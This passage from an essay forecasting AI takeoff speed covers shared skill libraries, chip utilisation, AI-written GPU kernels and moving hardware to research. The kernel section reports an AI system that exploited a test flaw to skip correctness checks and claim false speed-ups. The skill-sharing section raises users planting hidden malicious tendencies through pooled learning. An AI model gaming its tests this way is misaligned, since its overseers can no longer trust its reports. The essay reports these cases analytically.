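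The simplest method is for agents to write down what they learn so that other agents can read it, without changing the model's weights. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* points out that without such notes, everything a model learns in a conversation is lost when the conversation ends. The notes can be raw records of past attempts, general advice, or what *SkillsVote* (2026) calls skill libraries, which combine written procedures with scripts and a description of when to use them. Every copy can use a new skill as soon as someone saves the file.

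Patel doubts that notes are enough to pass on a skill. He compares them to teaching the saxophone by letting each student try once and then write instructions for the next, who has never held one. Mowshowitz replies that an AI's notes can run to millions of words and include working programs, and that a company can run the same AI from the same starting state as often as it likes. Both are partly right about AI research, where a debugging script is easy to pass on but knowing which experiment to run next is harder to teach through notes.

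### What experiments with shared skills have found

Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillClaw*, tested a shared skill library with eight simulated users over six days. Every night, an AI read the transcripts of all the users' sessions and proposed changes to the skills. The system kept a change only if it beat the existing version in a test. Scores rose in all four categories that the team reported:

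| Type of task | Day 1 | Day 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Social interaction | 54.0% | 60.3% |
| Search and retrieval | 22.7% | 34.5% |
| Creative work | 11.6% | 21.8% |
| Safety | 24.0% | 32.0% |

Some of the improvement is probably luck. All of the gain in safety and more than a third of the gain in search appeared after nights when the system changed no skills and only retested the same ones. The system also ran out of improvements quickly. It accepted the changes it proposed on the first night in all four categories, but rejected 13 of 15 batches on later nights. The experiment uses the first day as its baseline, rather than eight users who each kept a private library, so it can't separate the benefit of sharing from the benefit of practice.

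A smaller test in the same paper shows that skill files fix missing procedures but do much less for reasoning. After one round of changes, the score for saving a report in the right place rose from 28% to 100%, while the score for working out deadlines rose only from 41% to 48%.

In *FederatedSkill*, Yang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested agents that shared edits to their skill libraries, but not their transcripts, against agents that improved their libraries alone. SkillClaw lacks this comparison. Sharing raised the success rate by up to 44.4% and cut costs by up to 37.5%. These figures are best cases, not averages, and the groups were small, with three agents in the basic setup. The models' weights stayed fixed, so the gains came only from the skill files.

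When agents used different models or tools, libraries tailored to each agent did 12.2% better on average than one shared by all. Tailoring should matter less inside an AI company, where thousands of copies of one model would use the same tools.

There is less evidence on exchanging internal states. In *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025), Zou and colleagues let copies of a model pass their working memory directly to one another. The system was about four times as fast as one whose agents wrote to each other, used at least 70% fewer output tokens, and was up to 14.6% more accurate. The models were small and the tasks were ordinary benchmarks, so this mainly shows that agents can skip much of the writing. Patel imagined that such exchanges would leave "approximately no miscommunication, ever again", but a footnote to the same essay gives a reason to keep using something like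 words: having to put a thought briefly forces the sender to work out what matters.

### Removing the parallel penalty

In Davidson and Houlden's equations, sharing skills between copies would mainly change the parallel penalty λ, which they set at 0.6. People working in parallel repeat one another's mistakes, spend time explaining what they have found, and wait for steps that have to happen in order. Sharing could reduce the repeated mistakes and the time spent explaining, but copies would still have to wait for those steps.

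As an extreme case, suppose it removes the penalty completely, so that λ is 1. Having 30 times as many researchers then multiplies the pace of software progress by 30^0.5, or 5.5, instead of 30^0.3, or 2.8. The initial pace is therefore about twice as high. Since r is proportional to λ, it also rises, from 1.2 to 2.0. The ten doublings that took 3.2 months in the earlier example now take

(3/8) × 30^(−0.2) × (1 − 2^(−2.5)) / (1 − 2^(−0.25)) ≈ 1.0 month

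The faster start alone would cut the time to 1.6 months, and the higher r alone to 1.9. Smaller changes in λ still matter:

| λ | Initial pace compared with λ = 0.6 | r | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.84 times | 1.0 | 4.4 months |
| 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 | 3.2 months |
| 0.7 | 1.2 times | 1.4 | 2.4 months |
| 0.8 | 1.4 times | 1.6 | 1.7 months |
| 1.0 | 2.0 times | 2.0 | 1.0 month |

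The calculation keeps β fixed, since how hard improvements are to find shouldn't depend on how well researchers cooperate. Davidson and Houlden's simulations instead draw r and λα separately, because their best evidence is about r. A higher λα in their model therefore makes progress accelerate or slow down more sharply without changing r. Separate draws are reasonable when the uncertainty is about human researchers in the past, but a forecaster has to raise both r and λα to represent copies that cooperate better than those researchers did.

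Davidson and Houlden allow a factor of 3 to 10 for better coordination, but this only raises the ceiling, so it has almost no effect early on. When the ceiling is eleven orders of magnitude away, raising it tenfold shortens the first ten doublings by less than a day.

Nobody has measured λ for copies of an AI. A value of 1 would mean that a million researchers get a million times as much done in a day as one researcher, which is implausible however well they communicate. Even a rise to 0.7 would save more than three weeks.

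Shared learning could also make every copy more skilled without changing how well copies work in parallel. This would count as an ordinary software improvement in the equations. The trend already includes part of it, because AI companies have trained on user data for years and skill libraries are a kind of post-training enhancement.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

Copies of one model could also be worse than people at working in parallel, because they tend to have the same ideas and make the same errors. In that case, λ might be below 0.6.

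In *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026), Yang, Qu and colleagues had groups of AI agents answer benchmark questions together. Adding identical agents helped at first and then hardly at all, and two agents that differed could match or beat sixteen identical ones. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) finds that models from the same family agree with one another much more than models from different families, which weakens majority voting. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), five copies of one small model gained little from learning each other's strengths, because all five had the same strengths. In the IdeaTaste result, adding AI researchers also barely improved the proposals.

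A standard statistical formula gives a sense of the size of this effect. If N copies answer the same question and their errors have a correlation of ρ, averaging their answers is as good as averaging N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ) independent ones. With a correlation of only 0.1, 30 copies are equivalent to 7.7 independent researchers. A λ of 0.6 happens to give the same number, since 30^0.6 is also 7.7, but the two estimates diverge as the team grows. At 900 copies, λ gives 59 and the correlation gives 9.9. With that correlation, the result stays below 10 however many copies are added.

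A real research team would spread its members across more than one question, so the formula is too pessimistic for AI research as a whole. It fits best where everyone depends on the same judgement, such as which direction the company should pursue, because adding copies doesn't help if they all dismiss a good idea for the same reason.

Companies can make copies less alike. When Yang, Qu and their team gave agents different personas without changing the underlying models, majority votes on two of the benchmarks improved by about 1 to 6 points. A company could also use several models, or let groups of copies learn from different projects. Patel expects AI minds to become more diverse once they learn from their own different experiences.

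However, a fleet that merges all its learning every night starts each morning with identical copies, so a company has to choose between spreading each lesson widely and keeping researchers who think differently. Bad lessons also spread as easily as good ones. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel asks how a company that pools learning from its users could stop some users from planting a hidden malicious tendency in everyone's model. SkillClaw's nightly tests would catch changes that lower the score but miss those that do harm only in untested situations.

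### New learning that overwrites old

*The Future of Continual Learning in the Era of Foundation Models* (Bell, Quarantiello and colleagues) defines continual learning as the ability to acquire, retain and refine knowledge over time. Neural networks are bad at retaining old knowledge as they learn. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a small model new facts, then retested it on questions it could answer before. Its score fell by 89% after ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% when they trained only an adapter, and by 11% when they updated only the few parts of the model's memory most relevant to the new facts. The model learned the new facts just as well with the last method.

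Forgetting is a serious obstacle for current methods but probably not a permanent one. A company can mix old training data with the new, or go back to an earlier version if an update damages the model. Written notes avoid the problem, but *Prosaic Continual Learning* reports that Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, still brings up old notes where they don't belong, while newer models do this less.

A company could avoid both forgetting and interference by giving each copy its own weights and never merging them, but this would be expensive. Patel estimates that a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when one set of weights handles more than 2,400 streams of text at once. One person running a personal version might need over 100 times as much computation for the same work. A large company could have enough work to keep a few specialised versions busy, but not thousands of them.

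Forecasters disagree about when AI will learn on the job as well as people do. In 2025, Patel gave even odds that this would happen by 2032. Kokotajlo gave even odds for the end of 2028, because he expected automated coding to speed up the search for a solution. In December, Patel wrote that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years, with partial versions arriving much sooner. He doesn't expect the first company with a partial version to build a decisive lead, because competitors will see how it works and copy it. If he is right, much of the gain will arrive gradually before takeoff, which will start sooner but won't be shorter. If Kokotajlo is right, the gain will come in the middle of takeoff and would shorten the rest.

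Ryan Greenblatt, in a reply that Mowshowitz quotes, doubts that AI needs a new kind of learning. He thinks people mostly learn at work by noticing what went well and adjusting, much as reinforcement learning does. On this view, AI is behind people only in degree, because it learns less from each example and is worse at judging its own work. Pooling experience helps with the first weakness but not the second, and if copies misjudge their own work, pooling would spread those mistakes to every copy.

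### Whose experience a company can pool

Much of the most useful experience belongs to customers. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that AI companies currently win business by promising never to train on customers' data. If a firm shares its data, its competitors may soon be able to buy an AI with the same skills. FederatedSkill shares skill files instead of transcripts, which protects private details but not trade secrets, because the procedure may itself be the secret.

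Patel expects AI companies to offer discounts to customers who allow training and perhaps to withhold the best models from those who refuse. Forethought suggests exclusive deals, in which a firm's data trains an AI that works only for that firm. This protects the firm, but the AI learns more slowly than if many firms pooled their data. Forethought still guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn to do most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion, since firms that refused would fall behind.

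The restriction therefore matters most for takeoff as Davidson's Full Takeoff Model defines it, where AI has to master every kind of cognitive work. It matters much less for AI research, because an AI company owns its AI researchers' transcripts, can see how their experiments turned out, and can train on both without anyone else's permission.

Forethought also points out that newly invented AI techniques come with little training data, a problem that shared learning could reduce. Today's models understand the transformer because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it. A few papers on a new technique would not teach the next model to use it well. Thousands of copies working with the technique would produce varied examples every day, and training on these examples would help the next model catch up. Davidson and Houlden's equations leave out this problem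 too, so some of the benefit of sharing would only cancel a delay missing from their forecast.

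## Unused capacity in existing chips

A company can also run more AI researchers and more experiments on the chips it already owns, because those chips do far less arithmetic than they could. A chip working at 40% of its peak rate could do up to 2.5 times as much arithmetic. Better software could use part of that spare capacity without new factories or data centres.

### Measuring utilisation

The usual measure is model FLOP utilisation, or MFU, the share of a chip's peak arithmetic rate that goes into the calculations a model needs. (A FLOP is one addition or multiplication.) *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) gives the formula:

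MFU = (tokens per second × operations per token) / peak operations per second

Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter in use. Two are for making the prediction, and four are for working out how to change the weights. Suppose a model uses 10 billion parameters per token and each Nvidia B300 chip processes 7,900 tokens a second. Each chip then does 7,900 × 6 × 10^10, or 4.7 × 10^14, useful operations a second. The B300 can do 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second with 16-bit numbers, so its model FLOP utilization (MFU), the share of that capacity doing useful work, is 21%.

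The model in that example is invented, but the 21% comes from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives it as the steady rate for a training run on B300s. The leading American companies no longer seem to publish their figures, so most public figures are for open models and older systems. Google reported figures for its PaLM model and for GPT-3 in 2022, and Meta did so for Llama 3 in 2024. The DeepSeek-V3 figure is calculated from the training tokens and chip hours that DeepSeek reported.

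| Model | Year | Chip | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2020 | Nvidia V100 | 21% |
| PaLM | 2022 | Google TPU v4 | 46% |
| Llama 3, largest version | 2024 | Nvidia H100 | 38–43% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | Nvidia H800 | 35% |
| Beam | 2026 | Nvidia B300 | 21% |

On paper, a B300 is 2.3 times as fast as an H100, but at these rates it delivered only about 1.2 times as much useful arithmetic. The models differ too much for a close comparison.

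Papers also differ in which operations they count when calculating MFU. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) follows PaLM in counting the operations of attention, the step where a transformer compares words with one another. Beam's report leaves them out, which makes little difference because they are only about 2% of its total. *ForgeTrain* (2026), which tests training software developed by AI, includes a small model where they are 26.5% of the total, and leaving them out would cut the reported MFU by a quarter. *ForgeTrain* also compares its software with Huawei's and warns that the two may count operations differently.

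### Where the rest of the capacity goes

Much of the unused capacity comes from chips waiting for data from memory. A chip has to fetch numbers before it can calculate with them, and some steps, such as normalisation (rescaling a list of numbers), do very little calculation with each number they fetch. A monitoring screen can show the chip as fully busy even when its model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) is low.

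Training also spreads a model over many chips, which have to exchange results. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the loss from this exchange at roughly 10–15% with 64 chips. If developers also divide the model's layers into stages, like an assembly line, the later stages wait at the start of each batch for the first results. They wait again at the end, because weight changes are calculated backwards through the stages and the first stage finishes last. With p stages and m pieces of work per batch, the idle share is (p − 1)/(m + p − 1). Four stages and twelve pieces leave the chips idle for 20% of the time, which is within the guide's range of 15–25%. Cutting the batch into more pieces reduces the waiting, but smaller pieces use the chips less efficiently.

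Larger clusters need not be much less efficient. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, went from 384 to 12,288 processors and kept about 90% of the efficiency. Careless placement can reduce efficiency far more. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* warns that scattering a job at random across a 512-chip cluster can make it two to three times slower.

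Failures also leave some capacity unused. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours, yet trained for more than 90% of the time. Beam's model FLOP utilization (MFU) averaged 18% instead of 21% because the system runs slowly for a while after each restart.

Some of the arithmetic is repeated because developers often discard intermediate results to save memory and recalculate them later. MFU doesn't count the second calculation. If the whole forward pass runs twice, the chip does eight operations for every six that count, so MFU can't exceed 75% even if the chip is never idle.

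In reinforcement learning, the chips that update the model may also have to wait while other chips generate answers, because a model takes longer to generate text than to read ordinary training text.

### Why generating text uses chips less fully

During training, a model processes all the tokens in a text at once, because the whole text already exists. The chip can use each weight it fetches from memory for thousands of tokens. When the model generates text, it must finish each token before starting the next, so the chip uses each fetched weight for one token in each text being generated.

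An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second but can fetch only about 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes, and using it for one token takes two operations, so a chip generating a single stream of text does one operation per byte fetched and runs at about 0.3% of its peak. It has to generate about 295 streams at once before arithmetic becomes the limit. A model that activates only some of its weights for each token needs many more, which is why Patel's estimate for DeepSeek V3 was 2,400.

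Adding streams doesn't eliminate unused capacity, because each stream has its own stored context, which the chip must also fetch for every token and can't share between unrelated conversations. Demand also falls at night.

DeepSeek's published figures for one day in early 2025 allow a rough estimate of how much of its chips' capacity it used. Its H800s each generated about 1,850 tokens a second. Generating a token takes two operations per active parameter, and V3 has 37 billion active parameters, so each chip did 1.4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 7% of its 8-bit peak. The same calculation gives about 15% for processing users' input, excluding text retrieved from the cache. Including attention would raise the 7% figure, probably by a third or more. DeepSeek is unusually good at this kind of engineering, so many other companies were probably using less of their chips' capacity.

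A company that ran its own AI researchers could fill its chips more easily than a chatbot company can, because the researchers work through the night. But it might not want to, because filling the chips slows each researcher down. Suppose it runs four times as many copies on each chip and each copy slows to half speed, so total output doubles. In Davidson and Houlden's equations, the extra copies multiply the pace of software progress by 4^0.3 and the slower thinking multiplies it by 0.5^0.5, for a net gain of only 7%. Speed matters so much in that model that a company would accept low utilisation to get faster researchers.

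### The ceiling, and how to get past it

Usable computation is a chip's peak rate multiplied by its model FLOP utilization (MFU). Raising MFU from 40% to 80% would therefore double usable computation, but a second doubling would be impossible because MFU cannot exceed 100%. Raising it from Beam's 21% to 80% would increase usable computation 3.8-fold. These gains are one-off, and a doubling equals about 3.6 months of progress at the recent rate.

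Even 80% utilisation is optimistic for a whole training run. In 2024, Shah and colleagues' *FlashAttention-3* raised the utilisation of the H100 during attention from 35% to as much as 75%, but this took specialists and improved only one operation. A full run also spends time on communication between chips, restarts and many small steps limited by memory.

Less precise arithmetic gets past the ceiling by raising the chip's peak speed. An H100 does twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, so a run at 60% of the 8-bit peak would be at 120% of the 16-bit peak. DeepSeek trained V3 mostly in 8 bits, so its 35% in the table, which is measured against the 16-bit peak, is only 17% of the 8-bit peak.

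Training in 8 bits instead of 16 gives less than the doubling in speed expected on paper. *LLMQ* (2025) found that it was up to about 50% faster for large enough models, while for small ones the overhead of converting the numbers used up much of the benefit. Nvidia reported in 2025 that it had trained a 12-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens mostly in 4 bits, and that the model scored almost as well as an 8-bit version on a difficult knowledge test. But developers have already made the first of the two halvings from 16 bits to 4, so only one remains.

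Algorithms that need fewer operations also have no obvious ceiling of two or four times, because they reduce the work instead of speeding it up. However, many of them already count as ordinary software progress.

### Kernels written by AI

A kernel is the low-level program that runs one operation on a chip, such as multiplying two matrices. It specifies which numbers to fetch, where to keep them and how to divide the work among thousands of small processors. Brodsky, Kashmira and Mars (2026) note in *Kernel Forge* that models spend most of their running time in a small set of kernels, and that improving these has traditionally required experts. This work suits AI well because a computer can check a kernel's output and measure its speed.

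Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the best-documented case from a leading company. Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the better ones. It made a matrix multiplication kernel 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about 5% of the training time. AlphaEvolve also sped up an attention kernel by up to 32.5% and found a better rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity.

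At the recent rate of progress, a 1% gain is worth about a day and a half.

KernelBench, released by Ouyang and colleagues in 2025, measures how well language models write GPU kernels. Its 250 tasks span three levels, from single operations to whole networks, and a kernel counts only if it gives the right output. At first, the best models matched standard PyTorch on fewer than 20% of the tasks. By February 2026, *CUDA Agent* had reported 100%, 100% and 92% on the three levels against torch.compile, PyTorch's automatic optimiser. The paper calls these figures speedups, but they appear to be the share of tasks on which its kernels were faster.

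The size of the gains is harder to estimate. *LLM4LLM* (2026) collects results for the middle level, including some from a system called KernelBlaster, whose kernels averaged 10.2 times the speed of ordinary PyTorch on an H100. The geometric mean, which gives much less weight to extreme cases, was only 2.6. Suppose nine tasks run at the same speed as before and a tenth runs 100 times as fast. The ordinary average speedup is 10.9 and the geometric mean is 1.6. Only the speedup of the whole set matters for takeoff, and that is just 1.1 if all ten tasks took equally long to begin with.

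Some reported speed-ups were not real. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced that its AI CUDA Engineer had written kernels 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's. Outsiders soon found that one of the most impressive examples was actually about three times slower. Sakana then confirmed that the system had found a flaw in how the test handled memory, which let it avoid the correctness check in some cases. Apparently a kernel could skip the work and return memory that still held the right answer from the program it was supposed to beat. The *LLM4LLM* comparison gives the system an average speed-up of 1.36, with correct kernels on 82% of tasks.

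An AI searching for high scores will find any flaw in the test, so a company that lets AI rewrite its own training code needs better tests than Sakana had. A slightly incorrect kernel could ruin a training run without anyone noticing for weeks.

PyTorch is also an easy opponent, since AI companies already write special kernels for the operations that take the most time. *AdaExplore* (2026) compared AI-written kernels with expert code too:

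| Operation | Against PyTorch | Against expert code |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | 7.2 times as fast | 1.75 times as fast |
| Grouped-query attention | 18 times as fast | 6.5 times slower |

The normalisation kernel was faster because it read each list of numbers from memory once and did all the steps before writing it back. On attention, only 11 of the 50 attempts gave correct results, and the best of those was far slower than the expert version. The system also did poorly on matrix multiplication, which engineers have been tuning for decades. *Making LLMs Optimize Multi-Scenario CUDA Kernels Like Experts* (2026) reports better results, with AI-written code that rivals or beats Nvidia's own matrix libraries in several cases.

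These papers date from the spring, and models have improved a lot since then. Two obstacles don't depend on how well the AI writes code. First, as Brodsky and colleagues point out, most existing tools have been tested on isolated kernels with random data, and a developer still has to fit the result into the real program. Second, even a perfect kernel doesn't help chips that are waiting for another chip or a restart. *ForgeTrain* is more relevant to takeoff because it has AI develop the whole training system.

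### The factoring records

In September 2026 AI agents achieved a much larger gain on a different problem, factoring RSA numbers. These are products of two secret primes, published as a challenge. The record had stood at 829 bits since 2020. According to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020), that calculation took about 2,700 years of processor-core time on tens of thousands of machines. Emmanuel Thomé, who helped set the record, told Scientific American that the 862-bit number RSA-260 should take roughly three times as much processor time (*Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*).

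Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored RSA-260 on 3 September. According to kjfriedo's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*, a Slovak summary of Lu's account, he used the same algorithm and open-source program as were used in 2020, but Cognition's Devin agents helped move the heavy parts to GPUs, tune them and organise the work. It took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth some $414,000, and the main calculation finished in about two weeks. Lu estimates that the longest stage cost about a tenth as much as it would have with the best public methods. On 19 September, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude, as he reports in *RSA-896* (2026). This calculation also ran on idle GPUs, according to Ivezic's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

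A tenfold gain in AI training would be worth a year of progress, but I doubt these factoring records show that one is available. The public factoring software was written for ordinary processors, and few people had a reason to spend millions on moving it to GPUs. AI training has run on GPUs for over a decade, with large teams working on it full-time. The tracking site *Is RSA broken?* attributes the new records to faster engineering rather than a mathematical breakthrough, and that kind of engineering yields the largest gains where nobody has done it yet.

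The idle capacity was also small. Spread over two weeks, 4,900 GPU-days is about 350 chips, while the largest AI companies have hundreds of thousands. Factoring is unusually well suited to idle chips because its longest stage splits into independent pieces that any spare chip can work on, whereas a large training run needs thousands of closely connected chips at once. Small experiments and extra copies of an AI researcher could use idle chips more easily than a large training run, so spare chips could still add to research even if they are useless for training a frontier model.

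The speed does carry over. Agents took an old program and made it run well on unfamiliar hardware, and a record that had stood for six years was broken twice in 16 days. When a new type of chip arrives, or a new paradigm with operations that nobody has tuned, AI could shorten the months or years it takes to optimize software for it.

### The matrix multiplication result

Most of the arithmetic in a language model is matrix multiplication, so a faster way to multiply matrices could speed up most of the model's computation. The ordinary method needs about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen showed how to multiply two-by-two blocks with seven multiplications instead of eight, and repeating this on smaller and smaller blocks reduces the total to about n^2.81. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered the exponent to 9/4. In November it released a proof that no method can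 have a lower exponent, along with a version of the result in Lean that a computer can check.

The largest Llama 3 model uses matrices about 16,384 numbers wide. For n = 16,384, n³ is 1,448 times n^2.25. If that were the real saving, it would be much larger than everything else in this section.

A method with a lower exponent can still be slower in practice, because the exponent leaves out the constant factor in the running time. OpenAI's first proof showed that methods with the new exponent exist but did not construct one. Pass (2026) then constructed one in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*. Like Strassen's algorithm, it replaces a fixed set of block multiplications with a smaller set and repeats the step, but the blocks have to be huge before this saves any work. Pass calls the algorithm "galactic" because its hidden constants are enormous. If the constant were a million,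 for example, the method would only become faster than the ordinary one at a width of about 100 million, and one such matrix of 16-bit numbers would fill 20 million gigabytes. At the sizes AI uses, the new method is slower.

Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, says that the result wouldn't change practical computing. But the result doesn't rule out practical gains. Maier gives the lower limit in OpenAI's November paper as n^(9/4)/2 multiplications, and for matrices 16,384 wide, the ordinary method uses about 2,900 times that many. A method with an exponent above 9/4 could still help if its constant were small. Progress on such methods has been slow, though. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where Strassen's method takes 49. Such methods also need extra additions and memory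 traffic, and they tend to magnify rounding errors, which is a serious drawback when the numbers have only 8 bits.

### Whether software trends already count utilisation

Davidson and Houlden's definition of software progress includes better utilisation, because it lets the same chips run more copies of an AI, but the evidence behind their numbers doesn't cover it. Epoch's estimates of training efficiency, like those of Gundlach and colleagues, compare how many operations different methods need to reach the same performance. A kernel that does the same operations in half the time doesn't change that number. If anything, it shows up as growth in physical computation, because Epoch's estimates of training runs count the operations the chips performed.

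Measuring by operations can also make software progress look better than it is. *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal* (2026) trained several versions of a model on 64 chips. A version with fewer active parameters led for much of the run when plotted against operations, but the comparison changed when the paper divided operations by MFU to show how much chip time each version had used. If a new design halved the operations but MFU fell from 40% to 25%, published measures would show efficiency doubling, while the company would save only a fifth of its chip time.

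Double-counting is therefore a small risk here, especially since public MFU figures have not risen steadily. A forecaster can add a utilisation gain to Davidson and Houlden's model as extra computation, as in the earlier example of a company whose computation doubles on the first day. If only text generation improved, and four times as many AI researchers ran on the same chips at the same speed, the pace would rise by a factor of 4^0.3, or about 1.5. The risk of double-counting is greater with trends in the price of running AI, because those prices already reflect how fully companies use their chips, along with cheaper hardware and changes in profit margins.

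## Existing hardware switched to AI research at once

A company that has tuned its research chips as far as it can could still switch other chips to research. A hardware overhang is a stock of chips that already exist, or could be bought, and that a company could quickly switch to frontier AI. The easiest to switch are those a developer already uses to serve customers. Rival developers and cloud firms hold many more, and outside the AI industry there are gaming cards and ordinary processors.

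Redirecting chips to AI research changes what they compute, but not how many chips exist or how much each one computes. It could therefore take days, whereas building a new chip factory takes years.

### Who uses the world's AI chips

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chipmakers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, based on each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations compared with an H100's. About 16 million of these were running if installation takes three months, or 12 million if it takes six. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, total sales would pass the equivalent of 50 million H100s by the end of 2026.

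The five American AI developers with the most computing power probably used less than half of the AI computing power running worldwide. The estimates below come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the shares assume a world total of 16 million.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% range | Share of running chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
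| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The other 62% probably runs open models, smaller companies' products, image generators and the recommender systems that choose posts and advertisements. Ownership is more concentrated than use. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use.

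In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computation to serve customers and half for research, including training. Research had the larger share in 2024. Most research computation goes into experiments and preparation, and Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* finds the same pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

### How the models pace the switch

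Davidson and Houlden hold computation constant, and the AI Futures Model follows a fixed projection of the leading company's computing supply, so neither accounts for a company taking over more chips when its AI reaches a milestone.

The Full Takeoff Model does include a switch of existing hardware, but at a limited speed. In Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, companies "wake up" to AI's value when it can readily automate about 6% of cognitive tasks. From then on, the share of the world's AI computation that goes into the largest training run grows about threefold a year, or tenfold in about two years, until it reaches a cap.

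Removing the limit on how fast the share of chips can rise would often save little time. In Davidson's simplest calculation, which gives an eight-year takeoff, the rising share supplies only one of the four orders of magnitude in the gap. Better software, better chips and more spending have to supply the rest, which takes nearly all of the eight years. The share reaches its cap long before the end, whether it rises gradually or overnight. An overnight switch matters much more if the gap is only one order of magnitude, because the company then crosses it at once instead of taking more than a year. In Davidson's simulations, a small gap combined with plenty of room to use more of the world's chips was one of the main causes of takeoffs shorter than a year.

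The calculation leaves out AI's help with research, which would make an early switch more valuable. But the room to use more of the world's chips has shrunk faster than Davidson expected. At the end of 2025, the Indiana campus that Amazon built for Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 3% of the world total. A training run that filled the campus could have grown only about 30-fold (one and a half orders of magnitude) before it used every AI chip in the world. Davidson expected that much room to be left in 2030.

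### Moving a company's own serving chips

If OpenAI had stopped serving customers at the end of 2025 and given all its chips to research, its research compute would have grown by a factor of 1 divided by the share that research already had. With an even split, research compute would have doubled. As in the earlier examples, a doubling is equivalent to 3.6 months of progress at the recent rate if training runs double too. After full research automation, it cuts the time for ten doublings of software from 3.2 months to 2.1.

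The reserve of chips that could be switched to research grows as AI products become more popular. If research had only a quarter of the chips, switching the rest would quadruple its computation. That is worth seven months at the recent rate, and ten doublings would take 1.4 months. Sevilla (2026) finds in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply them, which gives companies a reason to keep shifting chips towards customers.

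Switching hardware from serving customers to AI research would be expensive. Anthropic's revenue was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year in May 2026, so three months without customers would have cost it about $11 billion. A company that expected to reach superintelligence in those three months might well accept that loss, but it would also risk losing the customers for good and losing the investors who pay for its next chips.

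OpenAI's computation quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, or doubled every six months. A company that kept its customers and continued to grow at that pace would double its research chips in six months. A rival that gave up its customers to double its research chips at once, and could then no longer afford to expand, would lose its advantage by then. The switch makes sense for a company that expects the decisive progress within six months, as in the ten-doublings example. In a takeoff that lasts several years, it would probably leave the company worse off.

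A company could free some of its serving chips for research by raising prices, dropping free users or delaying a product. Moving half of the serving chips would raise research computation by 50%, worth about two months. Smaller shifts like these are more likely than ending service entirely, and could begin well before takeoff.

Serving chips are also poorly located for training, because a large training run needs closely connected chips, while copies of a model can run at many separate sites. Scattered chips that already run models could still run AI researchers the same day. Suppose a company splits its research chips evenly between running AI researchers and running experiments, and has as many chips serving customers as it has for research. If all the serving chips switch to running AI researchers, the number of AI researchers triples, and software progress speeds up by a factor of 3^0.3,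 or 1.39. Ten doublings then take 2.3 months, compared with 2.1 if the company could divide the extra chips evenly between researchers and experiments. Scatter therefore slows research only slightly, but the company still couldn't do the larger training run.

It could enlarge that run by taking well-connected chips from experiments, which use most research computation, but this would slow the search for better methods until the run ended.

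### Taking over other companies' chips

A leading company could also buy or rent its rivals' chips. If its AI is much better than theirs, each chip is worth more to it than to them, so it can outbid them. This would not increase the world's total computing power, but the speed of takeoff depends mainly on how fast the leader progresses.

AI developers already rent hardware from rivals on a modest scale. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. Counting only Colossus 1, that is at most $50,000 a year per H100-equivalent, and including the part of Colossus 2 lowers the figure. At $50,000 each, renting all the hardware that the other four developers were using at the end of 2025 would cost OpenAI almost $220 billion a year, compared with the roughly $50 billion it planned to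 spend on computation in 2026.

The table shows what OpenAI could have gained at the end of 2025 if money and contracts had not limited it. The baseline assumes that OpenAI used half of its own chips for research, and the conversions are the same as before.

| Chips devoted to research | Research computation | Progress gained at the recent rate | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of OpenAI's chips | 1 | None | 3.2 months |
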